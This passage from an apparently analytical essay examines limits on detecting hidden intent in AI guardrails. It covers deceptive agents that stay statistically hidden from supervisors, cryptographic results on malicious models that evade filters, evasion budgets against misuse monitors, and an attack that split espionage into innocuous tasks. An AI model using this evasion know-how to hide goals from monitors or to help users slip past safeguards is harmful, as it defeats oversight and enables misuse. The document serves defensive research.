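where a larger λ means that it cares more about staying hidden. The supervisor uses the likelihood-ratio test, the best one available. In one example, the agent has to cross an area where some regions are under fire, and the supervisor wants it to go as fast as possible and inspect the area on the way. The reference policy includes some randomness, and 4 percent of the paths it produces happen to avoid the fire. The agent simulates many such paths and favors the ones that suit it. The less it cares about detection, the more often it stays safe.

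This works only because the reference policy is random. If honest agents always did the same thing, any departure from it could reveal a deceptive agent with certainty. The public's requests to an AI system vary far more than a robot's movements, so a harmful user has plenty of room to blend in. *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (Patil, 2025) applies the same measure of stealth to attacks on physical control systems and to ways of limiting the damage.

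Karabag and colleagues give a grid-world example in which deception is harder to detect when the reference policy leaves the agent more freedom. The grid has 400 cells. The supervisor wants the agent to visit a yellow cell and then a green one, while the agent wants to reach a red cell 30 percent of the time. Under a strict reference policy, which almost fixes the path, an honest agent reaches the red cell about 3 times in 100,000, and the best deceptive policy has a KL divergence of 2.975 from the reference policy. Under a looser reference policy, an honest agent reaches the red cell 7 times in 1,000, and the divergence falls to 0.899.

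### What a harmful user still has to ask for

The agent can't reduce the KL to zero in either case, because it still has to reach the red cell more often than an honest agent would. Karabag and colleagues give a lower bound for this, using the same formula as for hits and false alarms, but now a is how often the agent gets the outcome it wants and b is how often an honest agent gets it. For the two policies in the grid world, the formula gives 2.51 and 0.88, so most of the evidence comes from the outcome itself, and a better route could hardly have hidden more.

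For an AI system, the corresponding outcome is the user asking for the help they want. If every harmful user has to ask for a particular kind of help, a is 1 and the KL is at least ln(1/b), where b is the share of harmless users who also ask for it. The table shows the consequences when 1 user in 10,000 is harmful.

| Harmless users who ask for the same help | Minimum KL | Share of those asking who are harmful |
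| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | 2.3 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 11.5 | 91% |

In the first row, a single request provides as much evidence as 115 conversations at 0.02 each, but almost everyone who makes it is harmless. In the last row, the request reveals the user's goal however politely they phrase it.

Harmful users can also ask less often. Khilar calculates how many useful queries a copier could make before the monitor would be expected to notice, supposing the monitor knows which accounts to watch. In the data, 1.48 percent of ordinary users' queries fell in the area that the copier wanted. At that rate, a copier could make about 291 useful queries out of 19,680 over twelve weeks without departing from normal behavior. With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the copier could add only about 51 more before the monitor would be expected to notice. This extra number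 grows with the square root of the total number of queries, so four times as many queries would double it to about 102.

Khilar also trained a small model on the answers that each campaign would collect, to measure how much this restraint reduces the benefit. Before training, the model solved 3.5 percent of problems on a school mathematics test. An undisguised campaign of 3,000 queries raised its score by 10.4 percentage points. The campaign that was theoretically hardest to detect raised it by 2.2 points, and the most successful campaign that escaped every detector raised it by 4.4. Staying hidden therefore reduced the gain by at least 58 percent. These results come from one small model and one 400-problem test, so the exact percentages could easily differ with other models or tests.

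In experiments, models that already had the skill and needed only to learn the answer format learned almost as much from natural-looking queries as from suspicious ones. By analogy, an expert who needs one missing detail can probably hide more easily than a beginner who needs everything explained. Someone who is copying a model and has their own customers may not need to imitate ordinary users, because they can pass on their customers' requests.

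### The argument against reading intent

These results make it possible to state the case against intent-based guardrails precisely:

1. A guardrail acts only on the trace.
2. A harmful user can produce the same trace as a harmless one at a bearable cost.
3. So no guardrail can separate harmful users from harmless ones.

The first premise is true almost by definition. A more intelligent detector can't get around it, and neither can one that reads a language model's internal states, because the model computes those states from the same trace. But the provider has some control over what the trace includes. Garland recommends that universities collect drafts and hold oral examinations so they don't have to judge a single text alone. A provider can similarly add evidence to the trace by linking conversations and verifying identities, and a harmful user then has to imitate that evidence as well.

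The second premise is true of some requests, such as a thief's request for only the list of flaws, but not of others. If half of the harmless users who discuss the program want the same list, asking for it only doubles the odds that a user is harmful, from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000. Fewer harmless users ask for a working attack on a particular shop, so a thief who needs one is easier to distinguish from them. The main objection to the argument is that the premise is false for requests like this, and I think it defeats any version of the argument that covers all requests. The objection fails for the help that many harmless people want, which unfortunately includes much of the work that makes AI systems useful for security.

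The third step follows if the imitation is exact, since the total variation distance is then zero and the hit rate can't exceed the false-alarm rate. If the imitation is only approximate, the step is too strong, because some difference remains and a provider that can link enough conversations may find it in time. The conclusion also covers only users who imitate, and many don't.

A guardrail may be worth having even if a provider can't rely on recognizing harmful users who imitate harmless ones, because those users may still not get what they wanted. They may have to give up some help to avoid being recognized, and in Khilar's experiments the help that remained was worth less than half as much to them.

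The limit is also only an upper bound. A detector that could compare every possible trace might reach the limit, but a practical detector has to answer within seconds, and some differences between traces take far longer to find.

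## Limits set by computation

Two groups of messages can differ almost completely and still look the same to anyone who lacks the time to find the difference. Suppose one computer prints strings of 1,000 random coin flips. A second makes only 100 random flips and stretches them to 1,000 with a fixed, public recipe. The second can print at most 2^100 of the 2^1000 possible strings, so the first will almost never print a string that the second could have. The total variation distance between their outputs, which limits how far any detector's hit rate can exceed its false-alarm rate, is within 2^−900 of its maximum of 1.

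An observer with unlimited time could therefore tell the two computers apart almost perfectly by trying the recipe on every possible set of 100 flips. At a trillion tries per second, that would take about 40 billion years. Cryptographers believe that, with a good recipe, no practical shortcut does noticeably better than guessing.

Two distributions are computationally indistinguishable if no detector with limited computing time has a hit rate noticeably above its false-alarm rate. Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) make this precise in *Lecture 18*, notes from an MIT course on cryptography and machine learning, using a security parameter, a number such as the length of a key. The detector's computation may grow no faster than some fixed power of that number, and its advantage over guessing must shrink faster than one over any fixed power of it. Distributions with a negligible total variation distance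 are always computationally indistinguishable, but the coin-flip example shows that the reverse isn't true.

### The filter theorems

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, apply this idea to filters, programs outside a language model that block harmful prompts or outputs. They argue that some differences between prompts can be detected only through a long computation, so a model with time for that computation can act on differences that a much faster filter can't detect.

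Nobody has proved that such differences exist, so each theorem rests on a cryptographic assumption. A time-lock puzzle is a message that anyone can seal quickly but that takes a long series of steps to open, however many processors work on it. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. With public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message using a published key, but only the holder of the matching secret key can read it.

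| What the filter checks | What the theorem supposes | Filters that fail | Assumption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts | A malicious model that any user can trigger | Those much faster than the model | Time-lock puzzles |
| Prompts | A malicious model that shares a secret key with the user | All that run in polynomial time | One-way functions |
| Prompts | A malicious model with a public key, which the filter also knows | All that run in polynomial time | Public-key encryption |
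| Outputs | A malicious model and a matching measure of harm | All efficient ones, even if slower than the model | Time-lock puzzles |

"Polynomial time" here means time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the security parameter, so a filter can be slower than the model. In all three theorems about prompts, the innocent prompts have to be varied, and a filter can't succeed by rejecting everything. The malicious model answers almost all innocent prompts exactly as an ordinary model would, so testing it on them would be unlikely to reveal anything.

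The theorem about outputs concerns harm that is hard to recognize. Ball and colleagues give the example of a business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients to cut costs. They measure harm by its eventual effects in the world, which neither the model nor the filter has access to in advance.

### What the theorems leave open

The theorems prove that, for any ordinary model, someone could build a malicious counterpart that can't be protected by any external filter much faster than itself. Marinov and Fitzgerald, whose course lecturer, Gluch, was one of the researchers who proved the theorems, point out that this doesn't make the ordinary model vulnerable. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) extends the results to any filter-based system and any future technology, which the theorems don't support.

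The time-lock theorem leaves out a wide range of filters. It covers only those whose running time grows more slowly than t^ε, where t is the model's running time and ε is some constant between 0 and 1. For example, if t is 10^12 steps and ε is 0.5, then, ignoring constant factors, the theorem covers filters limited to well under a million steps. That excludes a filter that runs for a hundredth as long as the model. If ε is 0.9, the theorem covers that filter but not one that runs for half as long as the model.

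In the time-lock theorem, only steps that must run one after another count, so a filter benefits from more time but not from more processors. The theorem doesn't apply to a small filter that can run as long as the model, or to a slow review after the conversation has ended.

The more important gap for guardrails that read intent is that these theorems concern prompts that trigger harmful output, not the purpose behind an ordinary request. When the thief and the maintainer both ask for the payment program's flaws, their messages contain no hidden difference for a filter to find, even with unlimited computing time. The theorem about outputs doesn't describe this case either, because its measure of harm depends only on the output and would give the list of flaws the same score whoever received it.

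The computational limit adds to the statistical one because, even when the messages of harmful and harmless users differ, the difference may take too long to find.

### Are the constructions too contrived?

Ball and colleagues accept that the models in their proofs may seem contrived. In the published version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) argue that an outside body that can't inspect a model's internals needs a filter that works for every model, so a single counterexample is enough. This is a good argument about a regulator that has to approve models from companies it doesn't trust. It is much weaker for a provider that trained its own model and has no reason to build in a secret mode, although the provider might not know everything its training produced.

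The 2025 paper also cites a 2016 theft in which an attacker took more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain by exploiting a type of flaw that had seemed artificial. The theft shows that flaws that seem contrived sometimes matter, but not how often, because nobody keeps a list of the ones that never did.

The experiments in the 2026 version are less convincing. The researchers ran 1,097 known attack prompts past two small filters. One missed 34 percent of them and the other 79 percent, and simple disguises raised these figures to as much as 88 and 92 percent. The first filter's increase fits the theory. But a filter that misses 79 percent of undisguised attacks is weak, and a better one of the same size might have caught many more.

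Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, object specifically to the theorem about outputs because it changes the model and the standard of harm together. The model can then leave a secret mark in its output that the filter can't read, and the new standard can count any output with that mark as harmful. Providers don't usually face a standard of harm designed around their models' secret marks, so the theorem probably has little bearing on ordinary harmful text.

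### Judgment inside the model

In 2025, Ball and colleagues concluded that an aligned AI system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgment. In the 2026 version, they left this claim out of the title, abstract and conclusion, and concluded instead that filtering needs access to the model's internals and that safety must get at least as many resources as capability. Even this conclusion goes beyond what the time-lock theorem proves, because the theorem doesn't cover a filter with half the model's running time.

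The stronger claim depends on the argument that a filter as capable as the model would be pointless. If people could trust such a filter, they could use it in place of the model, and if they couldn't, they would need a way to check the filter. Ball and colleagues use this argument against Bengio and others' proposal for a "Scientist AI", a system without goals of its own that could monitor other AI systems.

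But a system might be able to judge a program reliably without being able to write it. Villa and colleagues prove that if a model reliably meets one requirement and a separate judge reliably checks another, even under attack, then the two together meet both. They expect the judge to be about as complex as the model, which fits the time-lock theorem, but it can be a separate system. Their result doesn't show how to build a reliable judge, which is the hard part.

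The time-lock theorem doesn't apply to a model that judges intent itself, because the model has time to work out any instruction it is able to follow. It may still judge the instruction badly. Ball and colleagues describe a follow-up study by Fairoze and others in which several commercial models, despite their built-in safety training, failed to detect hidden commands that they could eventually recover and carry out.

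Moving judgment into the model also doesn't help with harm that nobody can foresee. Ball and colleagues suggest that sometimes the only way to judge an action is to carry it out in the world, and an honest model that wrote a business plan might be no better than a filter at predicting the plan's effects. A model that judges intent may detect more in a conversation than a small filter would, but the statistical limit still applies to it.

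### Do the assumptions still hold?

All three assumptions remain unproved. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* lists the security of public-key encryption among the open mathematical questions with serious practical consequences. The assumption that one-way functions exist is safer, because public-key encryption requires them.

Breaking one encryption scheme wouldn't refute the assumption that a secure one exists. The time-lock theorem is more vulnerable because its formal proof uses a particular puzzle. Anyone who could factor large numbers quickly could solve that puzzle, and a large quantum computer could do so. Puzzles based on learning with errors, a problem about lattices, might resist quantum computers, but Ball and colleagues left open whether the proof can be adapted to them.

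### How hard it is to plan an ambiguous route

Hiding a goal also takes computation. A k-ambiguous plan reaches the real goal while leaving a trace that fits at least k goals. Kulkarni and colleagues state that deciding whether such a plan exists is EXPSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows at most exponentially with the length of the problem's description.

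One half of their proof shows that exponential memory is enough. If n yes-or-no facts describe the world, there are 2^n states and 2^(2^n) sets of states that the observer might consider possible. With only 10 facts, that is 1,024 states and about 10^308 sets. A plan may have to pass through an enormous number of these sets, but it never needs to return to the same state with the observer's set unchanged, because the agent could skip the steps in between. A program can therefore guess the plan one action at a time, remembering only the current state, the current set and a count of the steps. The set takes 2^n bits, one for each state. (A theorem by Savitch shows how to replace the guessing with a systematic search without using much more memory.)

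The other half compares the problem to planning blind. A blind agent doesn't know which of several states it starts from and observes nothing along the way, so it needs one sequence of actions that works from every possible starting state. Earlier researchers had shown that finding such a sequence is EXPSPACE-complete, and Kulkarni and colleagues translate that problem into their own framework.

This second half of the argument doesn't seem to work for k-ambiguous plans as defined in the paper. A blind agent must bring *every* state in the set to the goal, but a decoy goal counts as possible if *one* state in the observer's set satisfies it. To show that a trace fits three goals, an agent needs only three histories that would produce the trace, one ending at each goal. A program can search for all three at once, storing only the current state of each. With 10 facts, this takes 30 bits, instead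 of the 1,024 needed to track the whole set. That would put the problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Deciding whether an ordinary plan exists is PSPACE-complete, so in this sense hiding a goal may be no harder than planning to reach it.

### How hard it is to check that nothing leaks

Guaranteeing that no behavior will ever reveal a secret requires verifying opacity, the condition that every secret behavior looks the same to an intruder as some non-secret one. *Comparing the Notions of Opacity for Discrete-Event Systems* (Balun and Masopust, 2021) shows that six versions of this problem can be converted into one another efficiently. All six are PSPACE-complete when the intruder can see at least two kinds of event. If the intruder sees only one kind, and so can only count events, five versions are coNP-complete,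 which is probably easier but still hard. The sixth, which hides only where the system started, can then be checked efficiently.

The usual methods for checking opacity build every set of states that the intruder might consider possible, which takes time roughly proportional to 2^n for a system with n states. *Speed Me up if You Can* (Balun and Osička, 2023) shows that much faster methods probably don't exist. The proof converts a logical formula with k variables into a system with 2k + 2 states that is opaque exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. A method for checking opacity much faster than 2^(n/2) would therefore solve such formulas much faster than trying every assignment, which many computer scientists believe is impossible in general.

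For a system with 100 states, 2^50 steps would take 13 days at a billion steps per second, and 2^100 steps would take about 40 trillion years. The true worst case could be anywhere between these figures.

### Why this is little comfort to an observer

These results describe the hardest problems of each size, but a harmful user can choose an easy one. Kulkarni and colleagues' program takes advantage of easy cases by first tracking a single state from the observer's set and adding more only when it can't find a plan. It solved problems from standard planning benchmarks.

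Cryptographers need problems that are hard in almost every case, because an encryption scheme would be useless if only a few of its keys were hard to guess. Worst-case hardness is much weaker, so it doesn't give an observer the same kind of protection against people who hide their goals.

A harmful user doesn't need an opaque system either, and may not have to search for a plan. The thief can think of a question a maintainer would ask and send it.

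## How well language models detect concealed goals

The limits described so far apply even to the best possible detector. Providers use language models, or classifiers built from them, which may perform much worse. Tests with agents that hide nothing are a useful starting point, because a model that can't recognize an honest agent's goal is unlikely to recognize a deceptive one's.

### Goals that nobody hides

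In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) tested four language models on standard problems from planning research: stacking blocks, activities on a campus, deliveries, and moving goods with dock robots. Each model received the rules, the starting state, a list of candidate goals and some of the agent's actions in order. The test was "zero-shot", meaning the models received no worked examples. Each model scored every goal and returned the goal or goals with the highest score. The baseline was Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi's recognizer, which counts, for each goal, how many of the required steps the agent has already taken.

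| Recognizer | Goals returned, 10% of actions seen | Accuracy, 10% seen | Precision, 10% seen | Accuracy, all seen | Precision, all seen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Landmark-based baseline | 1.3 | 45% | 39% | 99% | 89% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.9 | 67% | 28% | 97% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.6 | 47% | 15% | 79% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 44% | 16% | 45% | 32% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 0.1 | 3% | 3% | 25% | 24% |

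Accuracy is the share of problems in which the recognizer returned the true goal, alone or with others, so a model that returned every candidate would score 100 percent. This inflates the scores of models that return many goals when they have seen few actions. In the block problems, which had about 20 candidates each, GPT-5.4 returned 6.4 goals on average after seeing a tenth of the actions. It included the true goal 53 percent of the time, compared with about 32 percent for choosing that many at random. The baseline returned 1.3 goals on average and included the true one 44 percent of the time, compared with about 6 percent for random choice.

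Precision corrects for this by dividing the credit among the goals a model returns, so returning the true goal along with three others counts as a quarter. When evidence was scarce, the baseline had much higher precision than every language model. When the share of visible actions rose from 10 to 30 percent, GPT-5.4 became more selective about the goals it returned, which lowered its accuracy from 47 to 37 percent but raised its precision from 15 to 22 percent.

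GPT-5.4 had the most trouble with long plans. In the dock problems, where a full plan averaged 52 actions, it found the true goal only 54 percent of the time, even after seeing every action. The baseline and GPT-OSS both did so 93 percent of the time.

Surprisingly, GPT-OSS, a small open model, did much better than GPT-5.4. Gusmão and colleagues conclude that some models combine evidence well and others rely on what they already associate with a familiar task. But GPT-OSS also wrote roughly six to nine times as much text per problem, most of it presumably private reasoning before it answered. The required format put the scores before the explanation, so a model that didn't reason privately had to choose its scores before reasoning about them. Gusmão and colleagues leave open whether the reverse order would help. Long reasoning isn't enough by itself, because Qwen wrote even more and often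 returned no answer. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so these figures probably understate what current models can do.

Some aims are much easier to recognize than others. In *Which Truths to Tell*, Starace (2026) had language models play a text-based dungeon game as characters with one of four drives, such as gathering wealth or avoiding risk, and one of nine belief systems. Classifiers that saw only the characters' actions identified the drive 98 to 100 percent of the time but the belief system only 49 percent of the time. Good characters were generally harder to identify than evil ones, who exploited others in distinctive ways. Similarly, a guardrail may detect what a user wants from the next answer much more easily than what kind of person is asking.

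### Disguised requests

Most tests of concealed intent use disguised requests, such as a harmful question inside a story. The disguise changes the wording but not the information the user wants, so a careful reader can often recognize the goal.

In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) collected 1,275 requests that were hard for a group of simpler classifiers to classify. Six students wrote a one-sentence description of what each user was trying to obtain and marked the request as safe or harmful. They saw only the text and were told not to guess at motives it didn't support. They agreed moderately on which requests were harmful, scoring 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Their labels differed from the original dataset's for 27.5 percent of requests. The "true intents" in the title are therefore careful interpretations by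 students who had no contact with the users.

Ferrao and colleagues used these descriptions to train small models to state the user's intent before judging the request. In the most successful version, an 8-billion-parameter model earned a reward only when its verdict was right, and a larger one when its description also matched the student's. Its F1 score averaged 0.836 over five public test sets. F1 combines the hit rate and the share of flags that are correct into one number between 0 and 1. GPT-5.4 scored 0.815 without special training, and the best dedicated safety classifier scored 0.809.

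Much of this gain came from training with any reward, since a version rewarded only for its verdict scored 0.818. Both versions had to write down an intent, so the remaining 0.018 comes from rewarding the model for getting the intent right. That improvement is small but useful for so few examples.

F1 combines hits and false refusals into one score, which also depends on how many of the test requests are harmful. A detector that catches 90 percent of harmful requests and wrongly flags 10 percent of harmless ones has an F1 of 0.90 when half the requests are harmful and 0.15 when 1 percent are. A provider therefore can't work out from the paper's F1 scores how many harmless people the model would refuse.

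Ferrao and colleagues examined the errors of a simpler version, which had learned only to imitate the students' answers. On two sets of difficult requests, about two-thirds of its errors were harmful requests that it classified as safe, often because its description of the intent repeated the cover story. On a set of real conversations, many of its errors were harmless requests that contained alarming words. About 30 percent of all its errors were on requests that all three other versions in the comparison also misjudged. These included requests for information with both harmful and harmless uses, such as a program's flaws.

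### Stating the intent before answering

A provider can also train the assistant to work out what a user wants. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2025) calls this method Intent-FT. The training data included 100 disguised harmful requests and five to ten times as many harmless ones. For each harmful request, a larger model that could also see the undisguised version described the user's intent and wrote a safe answer. After training, the assistant described the user's intent before every answer.

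The table shows how three assistants did against an automated attacker that could revise its request over several attempts. Each figure is the share of 100 harmful requests that eventually got a fully harmful answer.

| Defense | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | GPT-4.1 mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None added | 88% | 99% | 98% |
| Ordinary safety training | 98% | 100% | 96% |
| Instructions to analyze the intent first | 32% | 89% | 60% |
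| Intent-FT | 19% | 22% | 40% |

Against a second adaptive attacker, the rates with Intent-FT were 7, 49 and 0 percent. These are large improvements for so little training data. The test is also more demanding than most because the attackers responded to the model. Telling a model to consider the intent worked much less reliably.

The figures can't be turned directly into hit rates, because an answer counted as fully harmful only if a judge model gave it 10 out of 10. GPT-4.1 mini's answers with Intent-FT averaged 6.5, so the 60 percent that scored below 10 still averaged about 4. Some of those answers probably gave users partial help.

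Intent-FT reduced false refusals by Llama and GPT-4.1 mini on a set of 250 harmless requests with alarming words, such as a student asking how to "smash" an exam. Ordinary safety training made both models refuse considerably more of these requests.

### Reading the goal and acting on it

A model may understand a harmful request and answer it anyway. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined this possibility in *Beyond Routine Compliance* while testing a training method that started with 72,000 trick questions, mostly unrelated to safety. For example, a person lives 50 meters from a car wash and asks whether to walk or drive there. Many models recommend walking, even though the person needs to bring the car to have it washed. Wang and colleagues hoped that practice with such questions would also make models look beyond the wording of harmful requests.

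They trained three small models on the questions, on 5,000 safety examples, or on both. They also tried a more elaborate method that trains a model to check whether answers are safe. The table averages results over the three models and, for unsafe answers, also over three sets of disguised harmful requests. "Unsafe" includes answers that the judge model labeled controversial.

| Training | Unsafe answers to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
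| --- | --- | --- |
| None added | 62% | 4.3% |
| Trick questions | 53% | 2.8% |
| Safety examples | 53% | 6.9% |
| Trick questions, then safety examples | 41% | 8.5% |
| Verification method | 17% | 4.2% |
| Trick questions, then verification method | 15% | 3.1% |

Training on the trick questions alone reduced unsafe answers as much, on average, as training on the safety examples, and it reduced false refusals instead of increasing them. But slightly under 1 percent of the trick questions concerned safety, and Wang and colleagues didn't test the training without those. The choice of safety method mattered far more than the trick questions. Adding them to the verification method reduced unsafe answers by only another 2 percentage points, and increased them in two of nine comparisons. Wang and colleagues ran each kind of training only once per model, so a difference that small could be due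 to chance.

Some of the models given the same safety examples had first practiced on trick questions. Their written reasoning showed that they were no better than the others at working out what a disguised request was really asking for, with success rates differing by −1.9 to +1.1 percentage points. But the share of cases in which a safety rule stopped them before they began planning a harmful answer was 14 to 16 percentage points higher. The models without that practice had often understood the request and started helping.

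Yeo and colleagues' results seem to suggest the opposite. They took attacks that had succeeded against the original assistants and added a description of the intent, written by a trained model. GPT-4.1 mini then resisted nearly all of them, and Llama resisted many more than before, which suggests that these assistants had failed to see the intent. Qwen improved only a little. All three models in Wang and colleagues' study derive from Qwen models, so the two studies' results may differ simply because different assistants have different weaknesses.

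Ferrao and colleagues found both weaknesses in one classifier. It often reported a cover story as the user's real goal, but it also sometimes described a harmless goal correctly and flagged the request anyway. A provider that wants to improve a guardrail should therefore check which weakness it has, because training a model to describe intent better won't help much if it already does this accurately.

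### Goals spread over a conversation

A user can also split a harmful task into steps that each look harmless. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested how well monitors detect this. A monitor is a second system that reads a conversation and gives it suspicion scores. They used 582 simulated conversations in which a user led an AI agent through a harmful task, typically in about seven requests, and 583 harmless conversations for comparison. Other conversations mixed harmless requests in with the harmful ones.

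An agent's earlier steps contain evidence that helps monitors detect harmful conversations. When each monitor could flag up to 10 percent of the harmless conversations, one that saw only the agent's latest message caught 78 percent of the harmful ones, and one that saw the whole conversation caught 96 percent.

Pramod and colleagues were more interested in timing, so they credited a monitor only if its first flag came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the harmful goal. By this measure, the monitor with the 96 percent hit rate scored 17 percent, and the best monitor scored 50 percent. Nearly all the mistimed flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm.

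Early flags aren't necessarily bad for a provider that wants to prevent harm. The monitor that scored 17 percent, for example, often flagged the user's message immediately before the agent's first harmful step. The timing labels are also rough, because language models assigned them, and two models chose the same message in only 67.5 percent of a sample. But if a harmless user might also take the flagged step, the flag is a guess about where the conversation is going, and refusing at that point would stop some harmless users too.

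With most of the models tested, the monitors that judged the agent's actions also flagged 28 to 48 percent of conversations in which the agent refused to take the first harmful step. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as errors because the agent did nothing wrong. The flags would be correct for a guardrail meant to identify harmful users, since the user had a harmful goal whether or not the agent helped. A provider has to decide whether a monitor should detect harmful users or harmful actions by the agent before judging how well it works.

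### Evidence from many accounts

Even a monitor that reads whole conversations can miss a task that a user splits across several accounts. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found that a standard monitor caught cyberattacks split this way about a fifth as often as earlier kinds of attack. They then built a monitor that combines evidence across accounts. This increases the total evidence, as linking one user's conversations does.

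The monitor first gives each request a suspicion score, as a standard monitor would. It then converts the request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and uses them to group it with similar requests from any account. If a request is fairly suspicious, or if its group contains enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model reads the group's most suspicious requests together and decides whether they belong to one harmful project. Most requests never reach this step, and about 99 percent are hardly delayed.

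Brown and colleagues hid harmful conversations among 10 or 100 times as many harmless ones. The table shows the share of attacks in which the monitor refused at least one harmful request, and the share of harmless conversations in which it refused something.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations affected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75% | 2.7% |
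| 10 | Across accounts | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 66% | 1.5% |

Linking accounts improves detection only moderately. With 272 harmful conversations among 27,200 harmless ones, a false-alarm rate of 1.5 percent would flag about 400 harmless conversations. To catch 85 percent of attacks in the larger crowd, the monitor would have to interrupt 4.3 percent of harmless conversations. A single refusal counts as catching the whole attack, even if the user had already received most of the help.

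The harmless conversations came from ordinary coding and web tasks, so the false-alarm rate could be far higher than average for teams of professional security testers.

Six people who could see how the monitor worked then spent two months trying to defeat it, while Brown and colleagues kept improving it. The testers found ways to delay its review, and Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a user who works hard enough to hide a goal can still complete part of a task. But the monitor also caught many ordinary disguised requests, because the testers kept reusing variants of whatever had worked. It became more likely to flag a request as related activity built up in other sessions, though within a single conversation that likelihood stopped rising after the first few thousand words.

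*TwinGate* (2026) describes a defense for linking related requests when the provider can't tell which ones come from the same user. It has to connect the parts of a harmful task scattered among more than 600,000 unrelated requests, without flagging harmless requests that happen to share a purpose.

### What the tests leave out

A test's designer has to know the right answer for every case, which affects the kinds of concealment the test can include.

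| Test | How the researchers knew the true goal | Did the concealment adapt to the detector? | Harmful share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gusmão and colleagues | They had the goal behind each plan | Nobody concealed anything | None |
| Ferrao and colleagues | People judged the text | No | Varied among five test sets |
| Yeo and colleagues | They started from undisguised harmful requests | Yes, in some attacks | All or none, in separate tests |
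| Wang and colleagues | Existing test sets supplied the labels | No | All or none, in separate tests |
| Pramod and colleagues | Each conversation followed a written task | No | About half in the main set |
| Brown and colleagues | They assigned the attack tasks | Yes, in the two-month exercise | About 1 in 11 or 1 in 101 conversations |

In every test of harmful requests, the harm is somewhere in what the user asks for, even if it is spread across several messages or accounts. Brown and colleagues, for instance, treated certain hacking exercises as forbidden no matter who requested them. None of the tests includes a pair like the thief and the maintainer, who send identical requests. High scores therefore show that a model can recognize a disguised harmful request, but not that it can tell what someone will do with an answer that many harmless people also want.

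Only two of the tests let the concealment adapt, and some of it succeeded in both. Pramod and colleagues say their benchmark doesn't measure robustness to an intentional adversary, so their 96 percent is best read as a detection rate for users who divide up a task without studying the monitor.

The proportion of flags that are correct also depends on how many users have harmful goals. *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) studied hidden agendas in text written by language models, not users' hidden goals, but the same calculation applies. When GPT-5.4 wasn't told which kind of agenda to look for, it missed 27 percent of hidden agendas and flagged 10 percent of texts that had none. At those rates, 88 percent of its flags would be correct if half of all texts had a hidden agenda, but only 7 percent would be if 1 percent of texts did.

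OpenAI's reasoning model o3 flagged 3 percent of innocent texts, compared with 19 percent for the older GPT-4.1, but it missed 52 percent of the agendas, while GPT-4.1 missed 20 percent. If 1 percent of texts had an agenda, about six in seven of o3's flags would still be wrong.

### A false purpose in practice

Brown and colleagues summarize a real case that Anthropic reported in November 2025. Attackers used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, in an espionage campaign against thirty targets around the world. They hid their purpose in each session by dividing the work into small tasks that looked like defensive security work. Anthropic later identified the campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions.

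A defender could plausibly have requested any one of those tasks, but far fewer would have reason to request all of them for so many organizations. This is probably why the combined evidence was more revealing. The case doesn't show how often linking sessions works, because a provider can't report the campaigns it never noticed. It also doesn't show that linking works in time to prevent harm.

Checking what users say about themselves might not have exposed the attackers any sooner, because people can mislead without saying anything untrue. In a second experiment, with 2,880 games, Starace built a system that tried to mislead the language models playing the dungeon game. In 88.5 percent of its successful deceptions, the system made true statements and chose what to emphasize, while 10.5 percent involved invented claims.

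## What a provider can change when intent stays hidden

If a thief and a maintainer send the same request, a better detector won't tell them apart. But the limits on detection apply when users' options are fixed, the provider only watches, the conversation is its only evidence, and it has to know each person's goal before it can answer well. A provider can change all of these conditions, though doing so usually burdens harmless users to some degree.

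### Redesigning the setting

Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014), in *Goal Recognition Design*, proposed changing an environment so that agents reveal their goals sooner. They rated an environment by its worst-case distinctiveness, the largest number of steps an agent can take while those steps still fit plans for at least two goals.

One example is an airport hall that passengers enter in the middle of one wall. The gates are four steps ahead, with domestic flights two steps to the left and international flights two steps to the right. Passengers can't move diagonally, so either walk takes six steps. Someone on a shortest path can go straight ahead for four steps before turning, so the worst-case distinctiveness is 4.

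A single barrier in front of the entrance lowers the number of steps someone can take before revealing their goal to 0, because everyone has to turn left or right at once. Both walks still take six steps. Keren and colleagues don't allow a redesign to lengthen the shortest path to any goal. Among the designs that reveal goals soonest, they choose the one with the fewest changes.

On larger maps, a planner can find the worst-case distinctiveness by planning for two agents at once. The agents start together and head for different goals, and each step they take together counts as slightly less than one step. The joint plan with the lowest total therefore keeps them together as long as possible. The total reduction must stay below one step, or the agents would take a detour to share more of the walk. In the airport, any reduction below a sixth of a step for each shared step is small enough.

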